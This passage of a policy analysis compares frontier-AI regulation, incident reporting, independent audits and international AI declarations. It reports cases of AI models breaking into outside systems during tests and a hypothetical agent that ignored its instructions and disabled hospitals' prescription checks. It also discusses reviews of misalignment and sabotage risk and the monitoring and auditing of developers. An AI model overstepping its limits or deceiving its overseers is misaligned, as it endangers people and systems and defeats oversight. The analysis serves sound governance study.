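In an early dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards it had promised in its framework for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. When developers write their own rules, they can dispute what those rules mean, which makes it harder for the attorney general to prove a violation.

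The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that dropped the ban, brought the text close to California's law and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and the attorney general can sue. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees depend on New York's general labour law.

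Illinois goes further by naming development itself as an activity its AI safety legislation regulates, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. The main disclosure duties in the American state laws still begin at release, but the commentary argues that assessments of internal use and annual outside audits let states influence earlier stages indirectly.

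### The federal attempt to override the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump tried to limit those laws by executive order instead. He created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered burdensome, and threatened some of the affected states' broadband funding.

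An executive order cannot cancel a state law. To block one, the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for example by unduly burdening trade between states. Otherwise only Congress can override the state law.

Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws say that developers cannot follow 50 different sets of rules. This is a fair worry about AI law in general, but a weaker one about frontier models, since New York copied much of California's text. California also lets its emergency services office accept a federal incident report in place of the state one if federal rules are at least as strict. Critics point out that Congress would need rules to replace the states'. In September 2026, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews compulsory. If Congress had overridden the states that month, developers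 would have been left mainly with the voluntary federal testing programme.

### China's checks before launch

China regulates AI through separate measures rather than a single law. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) list measures on generative AI services, human-like companions, agents and the labelling of AI-generated content. The most important for developers are the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Regulators can also ask where the training data came from and how staff labelled it, and can suspend a service.

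China's process is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence because companies wait for the regulator's acceptance before they open a chatbot to the public. Under the supporting technical requirements, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample. The questions cover political content, discrimination and privacy much more than biological weapons or loss of control. The measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so this control over release, the strongest in any of these jurisdictions, does not cover internal use.

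| | European Union | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Suppliers of general-purpose models; heavier duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California | Public generative AI services; filing if they could sway opinion |
| What developers publish | Summary of training content | Safety framework; report with each new model | Much the same as California | Labels on AI-generated content |
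| Deadline for incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | As little as 1 to 4 hours under general cybersecurity rules |
| Most severe sanction | 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
| Staff who report problems | EU whistleblower law and an AI Office reporting tool | Specific protection and an anonymous channel | General labour law | No specific protection in the 2023 measures |
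| Who enforces | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general; office in the Department of Financial Services | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| Position in December 2026 | In force; information requests sent | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force; companies file before launch |

### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose an American developer with $5 billion in revenue has signed the EU's code and sells a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer confirms that the model, working as an agent for a medical software company, ignored its instructions and disabled a system that hospitals use to check prescriptions. A patient in Paris and another in New York were seriously injured. Engineers have already stopped the agent and restored the system.

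| Place | Whom the developer tells | By when | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | The office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March | The date, why the incident qualifies and a short description |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March | Much the same, and whether internal use was involved |
| European Union | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Tuesday 16 March, under the code | What happened and what it is doing about it, then updates every four weeks and a final report |
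| China | Nobody, if it offers no service there | No deadline | Nothing |

The deadlines depend on the incident. If the Paris patient had died, the EU's code would allow ten days, until 11 March. If the agent had caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the code would allow two days. If the agent were still running and patients were still in danger, California would require a report within 24 hours. A company running the same service in China might have only until 1 p.m. on the first day to tell the provincial internet regulator, depending on the incident's severity under national cybersecurity rules.

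Now suppose an unreleased model gets onto the internet during an internal test and breaks into another company's computers, but nobody is hurt. California's law probably requires no report, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The amended New York act follows the same approach. In the EU, the developer could argue that the research exclusion applies.

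The break-ins of summer 2026 closely resemble this second case, so they may have fallen outside the duty to report, even though they led to a lawsuit in California and questions from Brussels. Lawmakers could close much of this gap by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, even if the developer has not released the model and no one is injured.

### A licence, or disclosure and liability?

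None of the Western laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. A licensing system would, just as drug companies need approval before selling a medicine. The main difference is that a licence applicant must show that its model is safe enough, whereas the European Commission must find a problem before it can restrict one. When the evidence is thin, a model would therefore stay off the market under licensing but could be sold under the EU's rules.

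Supporters of licensing doubt that fines and lawsuits can deter a company from risking more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and a safety measure costing $300 million would reduce the chance of a trillion-dollar accident by 1 in 1,000. The measure would avert $1 billion of expected harm. But the developer can't lose more than its $100 billion, so it would save only $100 million in expected liability and has no financial reason to adopt the measure. A licensing agency could require it. Compulsory insurance would help, but no insurer could easily cover a trillion dollars.

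Critics reply that delay is expensive too. If holding back a model for a month costs society $2 billion in lost benefits, the delay is worthwhile only if the extra checks cut the chance of the same $1 trillion accident by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can estimate such chances well, so an agency that had to decide anyway might approve dangerous models and block harmless ones. The power to block models would also give the government of the day a way to punish a developer it disliked.

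Disclosure rules require less of the regulator. They leave the decision to the developer but put its promises on record, so after an accident courts can compare those promises with what happened. A future licensing agency could also learn from a series of incident reports which tests predict real harm. The drawback is that liability applies only after someone has been hurt.

The case for requiring developers to get permission is strongest for publishing model weights, because an order to recall them does little once thousands of people have copied them. A licence required only for publishing the weights of models above a stated level of danger would cover fewer decisions than a general licence, and those decisions cannot be reversed. It would not prevent a model from giving a user dangerous instructions before its developer noticed, or stop foreign developers from publishing weights outside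 the regulator's territory.

### Can more rules leave a company with less control?

Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that regulation can weaken an organisation's control over its AI systems. Under pressure to look responsible, a company creates committees and procedures. Authority then spreads across departments, some of the new bodies have no power to stop anything, and decisions slow down. The company also becomes more dependent on outside suppliers, whose systems it cannot inspect even though it remains accountable for the results. For example, a bank might divide responsibility for an AI lending system among its technology, compliance, legal and data teams, so that nobody is sure who can turn it off.

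Frimpong builds this theory from earlier research on organisations and presents no new data to test it. He does not claim that it holds everywhere. It fits frontier developers less well than it fits banks, hospitals and public agencies that buy AI from others. In particular, the loss of control to suppliers hardly applies to a company that trained its own model.

The other mechanisms might still apply. In the hospital example, the people who best understand the fault would also have to help with three reports in their first two weeks. But each first report is short, and a developer that had already decided who could stop the agent would lose little time. A law that requires a company to add a committee is more likely to cause the problem than one that requires it to name a person with the power to stop a model. Frimpong similarly recommends concentrated veto power and clear routes for escalating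 problems.

Researchers could test the idea with emergency drills that measure how long companies take to notice a misbehaving agent and shut it down. They could run the drills before and after a law takes effect, and compare developers above California's $500 million threshold with those below it. If the covered companies added more procedures and became slower than the others, that would support Frimpong's argument. But the covered companies are also larger, and there are few companies in either group, so one round of drills would not be conclusive.

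### How ready are 24 countries?

In the World Internet Conference's comparison of 24 countries, Qiao and colleagues tried to measure the difference between having a law and being able to use it. Thirteen of the countries had high incomes, eight upper-middle and three lower. The researchers answered yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it requires approval for high-risk systems, and used the answers to place it in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. The top two tiers mean "relatively stable arrangements". They did not add up the results or rank the countries.

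About two-thirds of the countries reached the top two tiers for setting and updating standards, and more than half did for laws, policies and ethical rules. Only about one-fifth reached them for controlling how companies deploy AI, which includes the power to suspend or withdraw a system. Richer countries did better overall, but the lowest income group had only three countries, so a single country could change its results a lot.

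The one-fifth figure partly reflects how the researchers defined success. To reach the top two tiers for deployment control, a country's authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since January 2024. A government that has strong powers but has not yet needed them could score no higher than the middle tier. Similarly, the top tiers for incident reports require public records showing that officials handled real cases.

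The method can also overstate a country's results. Qiao and colleagues credited France, Germany and Italy with EU regulations, so one law raised all three countries' results. They could also count state or provincial rules in a national score. A "no" means only that they found no evidence in the listed sources, which penalises governments that publish little. The evidence stops a week after the AI Office sent its first requests. None of the indicators measures whether a country's rules have made a model safer.

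## Who checks AI developers from outside, and how independent are they?

Western rules for frontier models rely heavily on what developers report about themselves, so someone has to check those reports. Early in 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of its own staff. In May, METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, published a review of that argument. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

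No test of the model could have uncovered that mistake. METR found it because, like an auditor, it also checked the company's reasoning. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because other evidence supported it, including METR's own tests. Based on the company's report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes three questions that outside reviewers cannot answer if they can only use the released model. The first is whether incidents inside the company suggest that its models are misaligned, and whether training could have hidden signs of something worse. The second is whether the AI agents that staff use could do serious harm without anyone noticing. The third is how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

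### What auditors need to see

An outsider needs only public documents to check whether a company disclosed what it promised to disclose, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. An outsider can also test a model once it is released, as METR has done with Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without the developers' involvement. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should also be able to inspect a model's weights and internal calculations, retrain it to see which abilities emerge, and read documents about how the company built it.

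METR has gained more access over time. For its March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI, METR (2026) could read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and it asked the company more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot from about the same time in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. According to METR, the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

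In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like".

Preparing for an audit can turn up problems. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. While staff were collecting transcripts for METR in August, they found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

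### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It said that its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If a model misbehaved only in some situations, Anthropic argued, its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

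Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review only on the internal version of the report and called it "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training.

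The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An agreement on these grounds soon becomes outdated. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do catastrophic damage, that is little reason to think its successor will be safe, and Anthropic's models were improving fast.

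### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

METR tried to measure that improvement in a much deeper study. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

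METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

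The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out much of the reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this confidential information "could accelerate other AI developers".

Anthropic's August report had also given the public a simpler account than METR received. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the two versions. The public one said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was not false, but it left out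 how close to two Anthropic thought the figure might be.

Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed this threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. METR's review may have contributed to the announcement, but the filing's explanation doesn't establish that.

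### What can a reader infer from a redacted review?

People with inside access reached the November assessment's main conclusions, and METR could share those conclusions freely. METR also had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. The same right makes it informative when METR reports little or no such dependence. In the spring pilot, it stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

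Readers cannot check how, or how much, the redacted evidence influenced METR's estimate of "about twice". The published benchmark results are consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling, so METR presumably relied partly on what it saw in private. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different figure.

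Readers also cannot judge whether the redactions were justified, since caution and self-interest would both lead Anthropic to hide how it speeds up its research. METR has not always examined this question either; its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence. A second outside reviewer could read the full text with the sole task of deciding whether each redaction was necessary.

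Outside reviewers who get more access tend to publish less of what they see. For the October review, METR saw one document, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the result but did neither. For the November assessment, METR saw far more, but most of the best evidence was not published.

### Graded audits

Anyone told that a model has been "audited" needs to know how thorough the audit was. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes auditing but does not aim to sell it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, he and his colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels.

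Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, similar to the better outside testing that companies already accept. At each higher level, auditors get more access and take less on trust. Level 4 is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive auditors, and it could support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

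An audit's level describes how thoroughly the auditors investigated, so the same model could pass at Level 1 and fail at Level 3. Audits at the top of the scale must hold up against a developer that tries to deceive the auditors, which present audits do not. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal materials and written answers and let METR interview staff. METR acknowledged afterwards that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

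Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that words such as "audit" and "verify" yet fit outside checks on AI developers. Accountants check standard claims by settled methods, but AI companies do not make standard claims about losing control of their models, and researchers have no settled way to test such claims. Cotra would rather have the evidence published, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgements they can't examine. The lack of settled methods is a good reason to treat grades as provisional. It also makes redactions more harmful than in accounting, where a reader can at least assume that the auditor followed known rules.

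### Who pays, who chooses, who publishes and who is liable?

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, which avoids the rating agencies' conflict of interest. It depends on donors, and sought about $5 million for each of its main areas of work for 2026 (METR, 2025). However, it accepts free computing tokens from the companies and, like the government testers, depends on them for access.

Anthropic wrote in October that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. It also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture has sold services based on Claude in partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, so it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than METR does.

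Outside evaluators can have social ties to AI developers as well as financial ones. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. He also thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

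METR's reviews are evidence that these ties do not make it compliant. It called one of Anthropic's reports far from adequate and suggested that the company had passed a threshold without declaring it. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR cannot make Anthropic fix anything or stop it from ending the arrangement.

Anthropic chose METR, and the companies that signed the Joint Commitment will presumably choose their own auditors. A company's choice of auditor matters most when the company can also decide what gets published. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and an auditor would pass 20 per cent of dangerous models and 90 per cent of safe ones. A pass lowers the reader's estimate to about 9 per cent.

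Now suppose the company privately hires three such auditors, whose mistakes are unrelated, and publishes only a pass. A dangerous model would get at least one pass about half the time and a safe model almost always would, so the published pass should lower the estimate only to about 17 per cent. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications (Boero 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), although it can still demand redactions. A public register of every audit a developer commissions would deal with the rest of the problem.

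Liability is the least developed of the four. In the United States, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the accountants who certified misleading accounts in the prospectus. No comparable law covers auditors who review AI safety claims. Making them liable for all the harm from a catastrophe would drive away small non-profits, which could never pay the damages. A narrower rule could make auditors liable for false statements about what they examined and found, and leave the developer liable for the harm its model causes.

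### The Gujarat experiment

The clearest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants.

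The economists selected 233 plants at random for a new system. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year they also linked auditors' pay to accuracy. The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors. Plants in the new system also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the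 cuts.

The result is strong because the economists randomly chose which plants got the new system. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change mattered.

Evidence from other industries supports the same conclusion. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' working conditions and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before. Factories differ in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it is a reason to rotate the METR employees who now have desks at Anthropic.

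### Would it work for AI?

AI has only a handful of frontier developers and very few organisations that can examine them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do the same job. Assigning AI auditors at random might therefore mean choosing between two organisations. An engineer in Gujarat could also measure the same chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit. Nobody has set such a limit for misalignment, and two honest teams might disagree about what a model's behaviour means.

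The audits also mattered to the plants because the regulator could penalise or close them. A truthful audit of an AI developer may change little if no one can act on it.

Repeating a sample of the work should transfer best to AI. A second team could rerun one in five of an auditor's tests, or recount the incidents in a random set of logs, without knowing the first team's results. Anthropic has discussed evaluation with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, as EconoTimes reported. A central fund would also be possible if every developer above a threshold had to pay into it and someone else chose the auditors.

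### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check the results and could cancel a regulator's licence.

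This plan would bring in experts whom governments struggle to hire and let rules change as quickly as a regulator could write them. Unlike the self-regulator that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, the private regulators would answer to a government. But developers would still choose and pay their regulator, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

Competition could make this worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests carried out by licensed private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Hadfield and Clark's proposal relies on the government to catch lenient regulators by checking results. This could work for frequent harms such as fraud, where a lenient regulator's clients would soon stand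 out. For a rare catastrophe, the government might see nothing wrong until it happened, so it would have to count near misses and repeat some of the inspections itself.

California legislators considered a related design in 2025 in a bill called SB 813. An early version would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. The bill did not become law that year. Under such a law, a lenient certificate would mislead customers and could also help a developer defeat an injured person's lawsuit.

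## What do summits, UN bodies and mixed forums add?

An audit law or a licence applies in one country or bloc, while developers sell the same models almost everywhere. Summits, UN bodies and mixed forums try to work across those borders. People call nearly all of them "multi-stakeholder", but they differ greatly in who decides. In a few, companies and civil society groups run the organisation together. At summits, governments decide and companies attend as guests. On expert panels, scientists draw the conclusions.

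### Who controls the text

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, in 2016. Universities, charities and media organisations have since joined, and its board includes both company employees and people from outside the industry. Companies provide part of its funding. Staff and members write guidance together, such as advice on publishing risky research, but members don't have to follow it. The Partnership's 2023 framework on AI-generated media is slightly more demanding, because its backers agree to publish case studies of how they used it.

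Sharing decisions on guidance does not give civil society a say in what companies do. The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said it had learned from other members but had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly.

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Companies attended but did not sign. In Seoul in May 2024, companies made a separate set of safety commitments. About 60 countries backed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. In February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, supported the New Delhi summit's declaration, which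 dealt largely with access to AI and economic development.

Safety became a smaller part of the agenda as the meetings grew. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". At a press conference in New Delhi, the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, still warned that "innovation should not be rushed without safeguards" (Asianet Newsable, 2026), but his remark did not commit anyone to act.

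The UN General Assembly created an expert panel and a meeting of governments in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence once a year without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first time all UN members had gathered specifically to discuss governing AI, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Companies and civil society also took part, but the Dialogue does not negotiate binding rules. Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue* reports that the EU asked who controls the data and computing power behind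 AI, and called for support for developing countries that need people who can evaluate AI systems.

Supporters of a UN-centred system argue that no country's rules can contain a technology that crosses borders, and that separate national efforts leave poorer countries out. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) presents this case and criticises export controls as a zero-sum approach that makes countries less willing to cooperate. It was written for the World Internet Conference, with contributors mostly from Chinese companies and institutes. China favours a central role for the UN and has proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. The UN has the widest membership of any forum, but the American vote against the panel shows that it lacks the support of the government with the most power over the leading developers.

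### What the International AI Safety Report is for

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to support what became the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions before the Paris and New Delhi summits. Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors collect published research on what general-purpose models can do, what harm they might cause and how well safeguards work, and point out where experts disagree. Ministries in small countries can therefore start from the same evidence as those in large ones.

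The team behind the report does not test models itself or have any right to companies' unpublished results, and developers do not have to respond to its findings. The report is also slow compared with the pace of AI development. The February 2026 edition came out two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and several months before the disclosures that models had broken into outside systems during tests. The team published two shorter updates in late 2025 to reduce this problem.

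The UN panel will do similar work with a broader remit and members chosen for geographical balance. Having two panels is somewhat useful, since a government that distrusts a British-backed report may accept the same finding from the UN. But the same scientists may write for both.

### From Seoul to the statute book

The commitments companies made in Seoul are the best case for judging whether summits achieve anything, because they specified what to publish and by when. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later. They came from the United States, China, Europe, South Korea and the Gulf. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it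 could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

By late 2025 twelve companies, 60 per cent of the signatories, had published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied its best-scoring rival on each criterion would have reached only 52 per cent.

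Nearly all the frameworks had the same gaps. Companies did not put a number on the risk they would accept, such as less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that their models help cause more than 1,000 deaths. They described dangerous capabilities, but rarely said which ones would make them pause development. They also had no systematic way to look for dangers nobody had yet identified. The low scores partly reflect the researchers' high standard, since the companies had never promised to meet all 65 criteria. The missing thresholds for a pause are more serious, because the companies had promised in Seoul to say when they would stop.

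Legislators then made parts of this idea compulsory. California and New York passed laws requiring safety frameworks, and the EU's code of practice asks its signatories to have one. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The two state laws left out the strongest promise, to hold back a model that is too dangerous. The EU code kept a version of it, under which signatories go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

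Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one days before the Seoul summit. California's legislature was also already considering a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers write safety protocols, though the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The Seoul commitments probably spread the practice from three companies to twelve. That made the later laws easier to pass, since a company could hardly call it unreasonable to publish what it had already promised to publish. The summit probably helped California pass its later law, though nobody can say whether the law would have passed without it.

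### Five texts in eleven weeks

Leaders, companies and a king produced or proposed five more texts between September and early December 2026, after the summer's break-ins.

On 21 September, the signatories of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) were leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories call on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing". This request is odd because companies cannot make testing mandatory for one another, while most of the signatories could propose a law at home. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could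 set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach agreed levels of capability.

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. Unlike with the September statement, governments and companies signed the same text. The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the urgent needs, while Canada's does not.

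Developers that signed the Paris Call promise to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which matters because most of the American rules apply only once a model is released. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate", and in line with existing practices, so a company could keep that promise without changing anything. All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, but the text gives no date, which makes these commitments harder for outsiders to check.

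The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the Joint Commitment at the White House.

On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" when it presides over the G20 in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

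The Dumfries House Principles came out of a meeting King Charles held in Scotland in September with technology leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs discussions on international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks. Some of the ten principles require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans always to stay in control (Associated Press, *King Charles, tech leaders reveal AI development principles*, 2026). Others concern fair sharing of benefits, education and fulfilling work (Constantin, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, 2026).

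It is not clear that anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only participants who contributed, and says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system.

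| Text | Signatories | Promises or demands | Deadline | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Leaders or ministers of 21 countries; the European Commission's president | Testing before release, common standards, shared incident reports | None | UN members to explore a body that could enable verification |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six to nine governments and nine or ten companies, depending on the list | Shutdown mechanisms, published test findings, incident alerts, channels for whistleblowers | None | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
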